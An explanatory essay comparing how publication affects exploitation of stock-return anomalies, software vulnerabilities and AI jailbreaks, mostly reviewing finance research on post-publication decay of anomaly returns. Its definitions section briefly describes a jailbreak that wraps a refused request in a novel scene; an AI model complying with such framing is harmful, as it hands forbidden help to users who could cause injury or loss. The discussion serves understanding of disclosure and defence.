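# How publishing a discovery changes its exploitation, from stock anomalies to AI capabilities

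## What it means to publish and to exploit a discovery

Publication changes what people can do with a discovery, and the effect differs by field. A trading rule tends to become less profitable after publication. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 traits that predict stock returns and found that average returns were 58% lower after publication than in the original studies' data. Attacks on a software flaw, by contrast, can multiply after its details come out and end only as repairs spread. In both fields, more people learn of an opportunity and try to use it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question of what publication will change when outsiders find a wording that defeats a model's safety training, or when the developers' own tests show that a new model can do something dangerous.

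In all these settings, a discovery is knowledge of an opening that existed before anyone noticed it. Two parties can find the same opening independently, and the second finding is a rediscovery if the first party kept quiet. Several parties may therefore hold the same unpublished discovery without knowing about each other.

Disclosure means telling anyone outside the group that made the discovery, even a single company in confidence. Publication is disclosure that makes the knowledge available to everyone. Both can happen gradually. McLean and Pontiff use the month on the journal's cover to approximate when investors learn of a result, since some may read the article years later. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, likewise holds that disclosure is not a single event, even for a single flaw.

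To exploit a discovery is to use the opening it reveals for one's own ends. A trader exploits a pattern in prices by buying and selling, and a hacker exploits a flaw by breaking into a computer. The word carries no moral judgement here, since it covers both the trader's lawful act and the hacker's unlawful one. Repairing a flaw also uses the discovery, but it does not count as exploitation because it closes the opening.

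### An anomaly and the portfolio that measures it

An anomaly, or predictor, is a measurable trait of companies or their shares that has predicted returns in ways standard theory does not explain. Schwert (2002) points out in *Anomalies and Market Efficiency* that an anomaly may mean that the market offers a profit opportunity, or that the model of "normal" returns is wrong. Company size is one example. In 1981 Rolf Banz and Marc Reinganum reported that shares of small companies on the New York Stock Exchange had higher returns from 1936 to 1975 than the capital asset-pricing model predicts, which ties a share's expected return to how strongly the share moves with the whole market.

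Researchers usually measure an anomaly with a long-short portfolio. They rank all the shares by the trait and divide the ranking into fifths. On paper, they then buy the fifth that the original study found to earn more and sell short the fifth at the opposite end. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. The portfolio's return is the gap between the two groups' returns. If the smallest companies gain 1.3% in a month and the largest gain 0.8%, the long-short return is half a percentage point, or 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the market fell instead, and small companies lost 2.0% while large ones lost 2.5%, the return would still be 50 basis points, because it depends on the gap and not on the market's direction. Some traits are simply present or absent, including 16 of the 97 that McLean and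 Pontiff study. For these, the two groups are the companies that have the trait and all the others.

A pattern that shows a return on paper may not be profitable, because trading costs money. Schwert cites the economist Michael Jensen's test, under which a pattern is economically significant only if an efficient trader could make money from it. If the pattern reflects a real mispricing, trading against it is arbitrage, which earns a profit and shrinks the mispricing.

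Post-publication decay is the fall in an anomaly's average return after the study appears, relative to its return in the study's own data. If the 50 basis points above fell to 20, the decay would be 60%. Arbitrage may not explain all of this decay. Journals publish results partly because they are unusually strong, and some of that strength is luck that will not recur in later data. This selection bias would produce a decline even if no investor read the study.

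### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and jailbreaks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and four partner agencies extend the term to weaknesses in hardware and system configuration in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), at the AI developer Anthropic, describe a small discovery in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Their model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. FFmpeg decodes each frame of a video in pieces called slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no owner". Ordinary videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never get that high. But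 someone can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which is numbered 65,535. The program then treats an empty position as a real neighbour, writes outside its allotted memory and crashes.

The vulnerability is the clash between the slice counter and the reserved number. An exploit is a working way to use it. The simplest exploit here would be a video file that crashes the program, which security researchers call a proof of concept. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to do much more than that with this flaw, so a vulnerability can exist for years without a seriously harmful exploit. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, for instance by rejecting frames with too many slices. Writing the patch repairs the product, but every copy already running stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch, which is why CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from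 a vulnerable instance of it.

Zero-day exploitation means attacking a vulnerability before its public disclosure, and n-day exploitation means attacking it afterwards. Carlini and colleagues use the terms slightly differently, applying "zero-day" to flaws nobody knew existed and "N-day" to flaws that are known but not yet widely patched.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to get into a locked car, but give the instructions when asked for a scene in a novel where a thief teaches the technique to an apprentice. The second request is a jailbreak. Cisco, summarising a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes such prompts as ways to bypass a model's defences and use it for an attacker's purposes. The closest equivalent to a software patch is further training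 or a filter that checks requests and answers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can apply the change for all users at once, but it cannot recall or correct downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anyone.

### What a disclosure contains

The three fields also differ in how much a typical disclosure reveals. Details of one flaw, like the one in FFmpeg, let a reader attack or repair one program, while a general method lets the reader find more flaws. Fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes, is one such method, as is a recipe for generating new jailbreaks when the old ones stop working. The equivalent in finance is ranking shares by a trait and comparing the highest-ranked with the lowest.

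Some flaws affect more software than others. When Anthropic first used its models on cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data, the models found errors that programmers had made in implementing the algorithms. Later the models found mathematical flaws in algorithms themselves. An implementation error affects one library, whereas a flaw in an algorithm affects every program that implements it correctly.

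A discoverer can also disclose only that something exists or can be done. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began doing this in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the company or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date its deadline expires (Willis, 2025). One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* records that the team reported something in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The entry gives no location in the code. Google Project Zero (2019) considers such a notice of little use to attackers, because all sufficiently complex software contains vulnerabilities.

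A developer can announce that a model has a capability without giving others the means to use it. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but they withheld the details of almost all the flaws it had found. Other developers and attackers learned what was achievable, and forecasters learned how far AI had come, but none of them received a usable exploit. For some of the withheld flaws, the team published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but anyone can check that the two match once the document is published.

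AI researchers can also choose which parts of their work to release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, which can be released separately. The choice affects who can use the work. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and a trained network helps people who could not have paid for the training.

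### The range of disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe place approaches to disclosure on a spectrum from keeping a result secret to publishing it in full. The approaches differ in timing, detail and audience, which CERT/CC says are the three things security specialists most often disagree about.

Secrecy is at one end of the range of disclosure choices, and CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists it as "no disclosure". A fund practises secrecy when it trades on a pattern and tells nobody. An AI laboratory does so when it has a hidden result, a finding about AI capability that people inside the laboratory know but have not published. If the result comes out, the publication lag is the time between the laboratory reaching it and outsiders learning of it. Software companies sometimes attempt partial secrecy through a silent fix, in which they repair a flaw but leave it out of the release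 notes. The flaw may not stay secret, because attackers study patches to find the flaws being fixed. Google Project Zero therefore regards a public change to a program's source code as usually equivalent to disclosure.

In a private report, the finder tells only the maker of the software or the developer of the AI model. Such a report does not by itself set a date for telling the public.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the product's maker first and the public later, usually after a fix or a set deadline. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. Google Project Zero gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a flaw fixed on day 40 becomes public on day 70. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace if a fix is about to arrive. For flaws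 that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. CERT/CC uses "coordinated" more narrowly, for a timetable that finder and maker negotiate, and gives "responsible disclosure" as the label for one that the finder sets. Many in the field avoid "responsible" because makers and finders each use it to blame the other.

The finder of a flaw can still withhold details when the embargo ends. In what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, the finder describes the flaw but withholds the proof of concept, to slow down anyone trying to build an exploit. Anthropic uses a public ledger to disclose the flaws its models have found in stages. Before a program's maintainers hear of a flaw, Anthropic publishes only a hash and a date. Once it has sent them the report, it adds the status and estimated severity, and when the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of bug.

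Restricted access concerns a working model more than a piece of information, and it means that the developer lets selected users work with a model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could start repairing important software. In June 2026, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against its use for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A developer can also offer restricted and public access at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with vetted organisations able to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and biology work that the public version blocks or limits.

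Full publication of a vulnerability includes the proof of concept, and full publication of an AI model can include the trained parameters. Academic finance routinely comes close to full publication. McLean and Pontiff could rebuild their predictors, at least approximately, because they chose studies that anyone can reconstruct from public data.

### Three measures of exploitation

Statements that publication "increases" or "reduces" exploitation can refer to any of three quantities.

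| | Stock anomaly | Software vulnerability | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per exploiter | Profit of one fund | What one attacker steals, extorts or learns | Forbidden help that one user obtains |
| Total exploitation | Money in the trade, across all funds | Number of machines broken into | Number of forbidden tasks completed, across all users |
| Harm to third parties | Losses of investors on the other side | Costs to owners and users of the machines | Injury or loss that people cause with the help |

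Gain per exploiter and total exploitation can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, ten funds each put $100 million on either side of a long-short portfolio and earn 50 basis points a month, or $500,000 each before costs. After publication, there are fifty such funds and the return drops to 20 basis points. Each fund now earns $200,000, or 60% less, but five times as much money is in the trade and the funds' combined profit has doubled from $5 million to $10 million. This kind of exploitation is rivalrous, meaning that each user's gain reduces what is left for the others.

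The same arithmetic can apply to attackers. If five groups break into 40 machines each before disclosure, and a hundred groups break into ten each afterward, the average group breaks into fewer machines, but the total rises from 200 to 1,000. Finance researchers usually measure long-short returns, which track the gain on each dollar invested, while security researchers often count attacks, which tracks total exploitation. The first measure can therefore fall while the second rises, even for a single discovery.

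Harm to third parties is the loss to people who did not choose to exploit the discovery, and it does not closely track either of the other two. An attacker might collect a $50,000 ransom from a hospital that loses far more in cancelled operations. A thousand break-ins to idle machines may do less harm than one break-in at a power company. In the stock market, some of an arbitrageur's profit comes from investors who sold too low or bought too high, but the same trades push prices closer to what the shares are worth, which helps whoever trades next.

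Shevlane and Dafoe define the security value of disclosure as its net effect on the damage from misuse, counting the help it gives both attackers and defenders. They count only direct, intentional misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. A disclosure with a negative security value, meaning that it increases the damage on balance, could therefore still be worth making.

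## What happened to stock returns after anomalies were published

Stock anomalies provide an unusually long record of what follows publication. Researchers can rebuild a trading rule from old data and track its returns for years before and after it was published. McLean and Pontiff took their 97 predictors from 80 studies in peer-reviewed finance, accounting and economics journals. They accepted only results statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than one time in twenty.

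### Three periods and one regression

McLean and Pontiff divided each predictor's history into three periods. The in-sample period, which the original study analysed, averages 323 months. The middle period runs from the end of that sample to publication and averages 56 months. The post-publication period averages 156 months and ends in 2013.

The middle period, after the original data end but before publication, helps to separate selection bias from the effect of investors learning about the predictor. Selection bias should disappear as soon as the original data end, so returns should drop to their true level at the start of this period. Most investors, however, do not yet know about the predictor during this time. A further fall after publication therefore needs another explanation, such as investors reading the study and trading on it.

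To measure the two falls, McLean and Pontiff estimated this regression:

R_it = α_i + β₁S_it + β₂P_it + e_it

R_it is the long-short return of predictor i in month t, α_i is a constant that captures the predictor's in-sample average return, and e_it is the part of the return that the other terms don't explain. S and P are dummy variables. S is 1 in the months between the end of the sample and publication, P is 1 in the months after publication, and each is 0 otherwise. Because they are never both 1, β₂ measures the whole fall from the in-sample level, not an extra fall on top of β₁.

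If the original returns had been due entirely to luck, β₁ and β₂ would both be about −58.2 basis points, which would cancel the average in-sample return. If the returns had been due entirely to mispricing that traders corrected as soon as the study appeared, β₁ would be near zero and β₂ would be −58.2. If they had been a fair reward for bearing risk, both would be near zero, because investors who avoided the risk before reading the study would still avoid it afterward. The estimates were −15.0 for β₁ and −33.7 for β₂.

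| Period | Return in basis points a month | Fall from the in-sample return |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 58.2 | |
| After the sample, before publication | 58.2 − 15.0 = 43.2 | 15.0 ÷ 58.2 = 26% |
| After publication | 58.2 − 33.7 = 24.5 | 33.7 ÷ 58.2 = 58% |

Average monthly returns were 18.7 basis points lower after publication than between the end of the original sample and publication, a drop equal to 32% of the in-sample return. McLean and Pontiff attribute this drop to trading by people who learned about the anomalies from the publications.

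They call the 26% an upper bound on statistical bias because some traders learn of a result before a journal publishes it. Researchers present drafts at conferences and post them on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, where the average paper appeared about a year before publication. If hedge funds traded on those drafts, they would have lowered returns during the middle period, and the 26% would include the effect of their trades. True bias would then be below 26%, and the share due to traders who learned from the research would be above 32%. This assumes nothing else pushed returns down after publication. Some researchers dispute that, arguing that signals nobody had published decayed about as much.

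The estimates are also less precise than the round percentages make them seem. The 15.0 basis point fall before publication has a standard error of 7.7, so the data are consistent with a fall of between about zero and half of the in-sample return. Weighting each predictor equally, regardless of how many months of data it has, gives average returns of 40.2 basis points in the middle period and 26.4 after publication. Those are falls of 31% and 55%, so the gap between them is 24 percentage points instead of 32.

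### Signs that traders responded

Returns might have fallen for reasons unrelated to publication. Trading became much cheaper over these decades and hedge funds multiplied, which could have reduced the returns on every anomaly at once. McLean and Pontiff checked this with time fixed effects, which compare each predictor's return with the average of all the predictors in the same month. Journals published the 97 predictors at different dates, so most months contain both published and unpublished ones, and anything that affected them all equally drops out. With this control, returns still fell by 31.0 basis points, or 53%, after publication. The estimated pre-publication fall increased slightly to 17.9 basis points, so the gap narrowed to about 23 percentage points.

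Returns declined gradually, with no sudden drop at publication. In the first year after the original sample ended, they were about as high as before. They were then more than 20 basis points below the in-sample level until two years after publication, about 41 below in the third year and 43 below in the fourth. The gap narrowed to 20.5 basis points in the fifth year and averaged 33.9 in later years. McLean and Pontiff warn that splitting the data so finely makes each figure less reliable, but one would expect a gradual decline if investors read the studies at different times and needed time to move money into the trades.

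Predictors with higher in-sample returns lost more after publication, about 5.5 basis points for each additional 10 basis points of in-sample return. Traders may have pursued the most profitable predictors first, but the strongest results are also the most likely to be partly due to luck. The relationship was almost as steep before publication, at 5.3 basis points per 10, so it does little to distinguish the two explanations.

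Trading activity is more direct evidence. After publication, the number of shares traded in stocks on the buy and sell sides of the portfolios rose by about 19%, beyond the general growth in trading. It had already risen by about 9% in the middle period, which supports the idea that some investors were trading on drafts. Short sellers also responded. In the original samples, the proportion of a company's shares sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher on the sell side than on the buy side. After publication, the difference was 0.46 points. This test does not adjust for calendar time, so some of the increase may come from the general growth of short selling.

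Publication also changed which predictors moved together. Before publication, a predictor's return tended to rise by about 0.75 points when the average return of the other unpublished predictors rose by one point, and it had no relationship with the returns of published ones. After publication, the figure fell to 0.07 for unpublished predictors and rose to 0.64 for published ones. McLean and Pontiff interpret this as a sign that the same arbitrageurs trade many published predictors at once, so all of those portfolios move when they add or withdraw money. Luck in the original data would not explain this shift, though it could explain a lower average return.

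### Why the returns did not fall to zero

Published predictors still earned about 24.5 basis points a month, or roughly 3% a year, and McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that the returns had disappeared. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) gives three common explanations for why some of the return persists after publication. The portfolios may carry risks that the standard model misses, little may be left after trading costs, or frictions may keep investors from trading enough to remove the mispricing.

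Economists call such frictions limits to arbitrage. Trading costs are the simplest. If correcting a mispricing of 30 basis points costs 40, nobody will do it. Short sellers must also find someone willing to lend them the shares, and they must pay a fee to borrow them.

Risk limits how much arbitrageurs trade, even when trading is cheap. A trader who bets against a share that looks overpriced can lose money if a rival offers to buy the company and the share price jumps. This is idiosyncratic risk, which comes from the company itself rather than from the market or its industry. Traders cannot hedge it by taking an opposite position in the market, so they keep each position small. In a 2006 review of the literature, Pontiff concluded that idiosyncratic risk was the largest cost arbitrageurs face.

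A mispricing can also grow before it shrinks. Suppose a fund sells a share short at $50 because it is worth $40, and buyers push the price to $60. The fund has lost $10 a share on paper. Its clients, who see the loss but cannot judge the reasoning, withdraw their money, and the fund has to buy the share back at $60, which pushes the price up further. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that this dependence on other people's money makes arbitrage weakest when prices are most wrong. *Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026) cites two related dangers. An arbitrageur does not know when others will join the trade and may have to wait a long time for the correction. When several funds hold the same positions, one fund's forced sales can also cause losses at the others and force them to sell too.

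If these limits matter, returns should be lower where arbitrage is cheap, and McLean and Pontiff found that they were. After publication, predictors that relied on large, heavily traded stocks with low idiosyncratic risk earned less than those that relied on small, volatile ones. The regressions give only modest support for the stronger claim that publication reduced returns most for easily traded anomalies, although later papers often cite the finding as evidence for it. Most of the difference in returns existed before publication. Of the five characteristics McLean and Pontiff tested, only the dollar value of trading went with a significantly larger fall afterwards. Returns fell about 11 basis points more for a portfolio whose stocks ranked ten percentile points higher on that measure.

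### From slow drifts to quick jumps

Monthly returns can show how much profit remained but not how quickly traders took it. Ivković and Zekhnini studied the speed by following prices over the three trading days centred on the release of new accounting figures. They used data from 1994 to 2022 and 34 of McLean and Pontiff's predictors, all calculated from companies' financial reports. Earlier researchers had waited before forming their portfolios, to be sure that investors had the figures. For a company that published its annual report on 9 March, they typically started counting returns at the end of June or beginning of July.

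Before a predictor was published, the stocks it favoured beat the others by about 19 basis points in those three days and then kept drifting ahead for months. After publication, the three-day gap was about 66 basis points and hardly any drift followed, which left a smaller return for anyone who traded later. Across the same 34 predictors, the average monthly return fell from 53.2 to 18.8 basis points, close to the decline that McLean and Pontiff found.

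Profiting from a discovery therefore came to depend much more on speed. When prices took three months to adjust, a fund that bought a week after the report could still collect most of the gain. Once most of the adjustment happened within days, a fund that waited a week was too late to profit. Traders had to react almost at once or predict the figures before the company released them.

As a check, Ivković and Zekhnini repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen dates up to 30 trading days away from the real ones. The average effects were within a few basis points of zero, which shows that the jumps are tied to the release of the figures. The pattern also disappeared when they used annual figures instead of quarterly ones. They argue that this is expected because investors can work out most of a company's annual result from its first three quarters, so the annual report contains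 little news.

The 34 predictors varied widely around their average. Ivković and Zekhnini sorted them into five groups by how well each had forecast companies' next earnings before publication. In the group that best predicted good earnings, the three-day gap was 182 basis points larger after publication. In the group that tended to predict disappointing earnings, the gap moved 84 basis points in the opposite direction: stocks that the original studies recommended buying trailed the others by 40 basis points in the three days around the release before publication, and by 124 afterward. Someone who bought those stocks just before the release because of the published anomaly would, on average, have lost money in those three days.

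That reversal is hard to explain if investors were simply copying the published trade. Ivković and Zekhnini suggest that investors learned which accounting figures predict future profits, and in which direction. A company's report contains thousands of possible ratios, and investors can learn from published research which few deserve attention. Consistent with this, the predictors forecast earnings about as well after publication as before, so the information in the figures had not changed. Limits to arbitrage explain little of the variation in the publication effect. When Ivković and Zekhnini split the stocks by size, trading costs or ease of short selling, the effect differed by a few tenths of a percentage point at most, compared with 2.66 points between the extreme earnings groups.

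Their main regression does not control for calendar time, and markets became faster for other reasons during these years. UCLA Anderson Review describes a dispute over one well-known anomaly, the tendency of shares to keep drifting for weeks after an earnings announcement. In a 2022 paper, Martineau reported that the drift had disappeared for most stocks and credited the switch from fractions to decimals in share prices, followed by rules in 2005 that encouraged high-frequency trading. Two papers that journals accepted in 2025 contradict this finding, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam attributes the disagreement largely to differences in research design. Ivković and Zekhnini reply to the general objection by noting that journals published their predictors at many different dates, so a single change in technology or regulation is unlikely to have produced the pattern. This is a stronger argument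 against one abrupt change than against a gradual one.

### Who trades after publication

In *When Anomalies Are Publicized Broadly, Do Institutions Trade Accordingly?*, Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu (2019) looked for traders who might have caused the decline. They used the quarterly reports that US investment institutions with at least $100 million in shares must file. For each of 14 well-known anomalies between 1982 and 2013, they calculated the change in institutions' ownership of the stocks that a trader exploiting the anomaly would buy, and subtracted the change for the stocks that trader would sell. A positive figure means institutions traded in the profitable direction.

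Over the whole period, institutions as a group barely traded on the anomalies; the figure was 0.14 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the first four years after publication, however, it was 0.81 points, compared with 0.07 in the original samples. Calluzzo and colleagues estimate that this increase of 0.74 points corresponds to roughly $8.4 billion for a typical anomaly. When they included later years, the figure fell to 0.21 and was not statistically significant, as one would expect if institutions lost interest once the profits had shrunk. The timing roughly matches McLean and Pontiff's estimates, in which the largest falls in returns came in the third and fourth years.

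Hedge funds and other institutions that trade frequently led the trading on anomalies. Hedge funds' figure rose from 0.11 points in the original samples to 0.33 between sample and publication, and to 0.40 in the first four years after publication, so they evidently did not need to wait for the journal. Mutual funds followed more weakly. A remaining group that included pension funds, insurers and bank trusts traded against the anomalies even after publication, which helped preserve the mispricing for others to exploit.

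To link the trading to the decline in returns, Calluzzo and colleagues tested whether institutions' trading in one year helped predict anomaly returns in the next. It did for published anomalies, where more trading preceded lower returns, but not for unpublished ones. The test used only about two dozen annual observations, and trading could precede lower returns without causing them. Still, the result is evidence for the full sequence that McLean and Pontiff proposed, in which publication leads to trading and trading lowers returns.

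Other researchers have reached different conclusions about institutions. Wang, Yan and Zheng (2024), in *Institutional trading, news, and accounting anomalies*, found that institutions trade in the wrong direction on a large sample of accounting anomalies. *Taking Sides on Return Predictability*, by McLean, Pontiff and a co-author, examines nine kinds of market participant and 130 anomalies, and calls the earlier evidence mixed. The findings conflict partly because the studies measure trades over different periods. An earlier study by Edelen, Ince and Kadlec started measuring a year earlier than Calluzzo and colleagues, before companies released the accounts that determine which stocks an anomaly favours. When Calluzzo and colleagues extended their window back to that date, they too found that institutions traded in the wrong direction at first, then reversed after the accounts were released.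 Some investors may still exploit published anomalies despite these mixed results, since a minority of fast traders can move prices even when most institutions trade differently.

### What remains after trading costs

The returns that remain after publication are calculated as if anyone could trade at the closing price. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimated what an investor could have kept after trading costs. For each trade in 204 anomalies, they subtracted half of the effective bid-ask spread, the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. Replacing one stock with another takes a sale and a purchase, so it costs about one full spread.

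The typical anomaly portfolio replaces about 20% of the stocks on each side every month, or 40% in all, and after publication the average spread on those trades was 85 basis points. Trading therefore cost roughly 30 basis points a month, as much as the portfolios earned. Most large companies' shares have far smaller spreads, but anomaly portfolios also hold many small companies whose shares rarely trade.

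An investor would adapt the original trading rules to reduce costs, so Chen and Velikov also tested cheaper versions. These traded only stocks with lower trading costs, adjusted the portfolio less often, or kept a stock until its ranking fell well below the level required to buy it. For each anomaly, they chose the version with the best return after costs in the original data, so later results did not influence the choice.

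| Average of 204 anomalies, basis points a month | Before costs | Trading costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, in-sample | 68 | 74 | −7 |
| Original recipe, after publication | 28 | 30 | −1 |
| Cheaper version, in-sample | 61 | 17 | 44 |
| Cheaper version, after publication | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Cheaper version, after publication and after 2005 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Rounding accounts for the small discrepancies. After trading costs, the original strategies would have lost money even in the periods first studied. The cheaper versions were profitable before publication, but their return after costs then fell by about 80%, or by 91% when Chen and Velikov excluded the years before electronic trading matured. For a fund with $100 million each in long and short positions, the 91% drop would cut monthly profit from $440,000 to $40,000. Even these figures are too high, because they leave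 out the fees for borrowing shares, which average around 10 to 20 basis points a month, and the effect of large orders on prices.

Choosing only the best anomalies does not help much. An anomaly stronger than 90% of the others earned 91 basis points after costs in its original data, but Chen and Velikov estimate that it would earn about 6 to 10 in recent markets. Combining many anomalies into one strategy raises the figure to around 20. They do not rule out profitable strategies, and they cite a more complex statistical model that earned much more, but only when the smallest companies' stocks were included.

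*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) shows how much anomaly returns depend on small companies. It compares about 200 anomalies before and after the end of 2005. Because the split is by calendar date, it doesn't separate the effects of publication from those of faster trading. Across all stocks, the median anomaly earned 48 basis points a month before costs up to 2005, and 19 afterwards. Among roughly the 3,000 largest stocks, the median fell from 26 to 7.

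Some anomalies still appear to do well among the larger stocks, particularly those that favour profitable companies. The best earned 66 basis points a month after 2005, but Chen and Welch put its return at 6 basis points after adjusting for luck. With about 200 anomalies, a few will look impressive by chance, so Chen and Welch compared the spread of the results with the spread that luck alone would produce. They used t-statistics, which divide each anomaly's average return by its margin of error. If every anomaly's true return were zero, the variance of the t-statistics would be about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, which means that only about 8% of the variation reflects real differences between anomalies.

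## How much of the decline publication caused

Anomaly returns roughly halved after publication, but some or all of that fall could have happened anyway. There are three rival explanations. The first is selection bias, which would mean that the original returns were partly luck and the true returns were lower from the start. The second is that investors read the studies, traded on them and removed some of the mispricing. The third is that lower trading costs, high-speed internet and better computers helped investors correct mispricings of every kind, including ones nobody had written about.

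| Explanation | When returns should fall | Signals nobody has published | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | As soon as the original data end | Also fall, if someone picked them for their high past returns | Returns are lower than in the original US data even before publication |
| Learning from publication | From the first drafts until some years after publication | Hold up, unless they resemble published ones | Returns fall wherever investors can easily trade on the study |
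| Cheaper, faster trading | At the same dates for all anomalies | Fall about as much as published ones | Returns fall as each market becomes cheaper to trade in |

The predictions about timing differ because the effect of luck fades quickly. An anomaly's return in one month barely predicts its return in the next. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the average correlation at 7% after one month and zero after three. If luck inflated the original return, the resulting drop should end within months of the end of the data. In their sample, however, returns were down by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten, so something other than luck must have contributed.

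### Correcting returns for luck

A simple model shows how much of an observed return is likely to be luck. Let the observed average return r be the sum of a true return μ and noise e. Suppose that, across all the ideas researchers might test, true returns average zero and have variance V_μ, while the noise has variance V_e and is unrelated to the true returns. An investor who sees only r can estimate μ as some fraction k of r. The error is then

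μ − kr = (1 − k)μ − ke

and its average square is (1 − k)²V_μ + k²V_e. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the fraction that makes this as small as possible:

k = V_μ ÷ (V_μ + V_e)

The best estimate of the true return is therefore the observed return multiplied by the ratio of signal variance to total variance. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards zero.

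For example, suppose the standard deviation is 60 basis points a month for true returns and 20 for the noise. The variances are 3,600 and 400, so k is 3,600 ÷ 4,000, or 0.9. An observed return of 80 basis points implies a true return of about 72. If the standard deviation of true returns were only 20 basis points, k would be 0.5, and the same observation would imply a true return of 40.

Chen and Zimmermann's estimates for published anomalies are close to the first case. Nobody can observe true returns, so they inferred how widely those returns vary from the t-statistics. If no anomaly worked, a researcher would need about 16,000 attempts to get one t-statistic above 4. Of the 207 predictors that Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt, 74 had t-statistics above 4. True returns that vary about three times as much as the noise would produce roughly the distribution they found, which implies that published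 returns are about 10% too high.

Journals' preference for high t-statistics does not change the formula if publication depends only on the t-statistic. Someone who already knows that a predictor's t-statistic is 4 learns nothing from hearing that it exceeded a journal's threshold of 2. Chen and Zimmermann also consider their model pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers' ideas have no value on average before anyone tests them.

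Three research teams using different data and models arrived at corrections of 10% to 15%. One of them, Harvey, Liu and Zhu, argued in 2016 that most findings in financial economics are probably false. But Chen and Zimmermann calculate that the team's model implies a correction of only 13%, and that about 6% of published predictors have a true return of zero. They attribute the contradiction to loose language. Harvey and colleagues recommended raising the t-statistic threshold from the usual 2 to about 3, which many published results do not meet. Those results are not necessarily false, and in the team's model 81% of the results between the two thresholds are real.

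Chen and Zimmermann attribute roughly 12 percentage points of the total decline of about 50% to luck and 38 to a real fall in expected returns. Their correction for luck is much more precise than comparing returns before and after the end of the original data. But the 38 points include the effects of every real change, and Chen and Zimmermann mention better liquidity as well as trading on published research.

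An observed return of 50 basis points would imply a true return of 45 under Chen and Zimmermann's figure, but only 4 under the 8% that Chen and Welch found for larger stocks after 2005. Chen and Welch left out the smallest companies, which explains part of the difference. Still, luck in the original studies cannot explain why the true returns of different anomalies became so hard to tell apart.

Linnainmaa and Roberts reported in 2018 that anomalies were also much weaker in the decades before the original samples began, when nobody could have been trading on the studies. That is harder to reconcile with such a small role for luck. Chen and Zimmermann point out that markets were different then, with fewer of the small, illiquid stocks on which many anomalies depend. But selection bias would produce the same pattern, because returns that were high by chance in the sample years would not be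 expected to be high in earlier years.

The 10% to 15% correction also applies only to predictors that compare one stock with another. For forecasts of the market as a whole, Chen and Zimmermann cite a re-examination in which only 10 of 21 apparently successful predictors kept the same sign. They think selection bias may be a major problem there. The small correction for anomalies therefore may not hold in other fields, including AI, where developers choose which results to report.

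### Which anomalies declined most

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) looked for features known at publication that predicted how much an anomaly would decline. They rebuilt 72 anomalies and measured each one's Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. Among the 60 with a ratio of at least 0.3 in the original data, the ratio fell by 43% on average after publication.

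The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in the declines. On Falck and colleagues' fitted line, an anomaly published in 1990 kept all of its Sharpe ratio, one published in 2000 kept half, and one published in 2010 kept none. The original Sharpe ratios showed no such trend.

All three explanations can account for this pattern. There were more hedge funds to exploit a study published in 2005 than one published in 1990. Researchers may also have run out of real anomalies and turned to more complicated formulas that fit the data by chance. The US data end in 2014, so the post-publication record of a 2005 study falls entirely in the era of cheap electronic trading, while that of a 1990 study includes a decade of higher trading costs.

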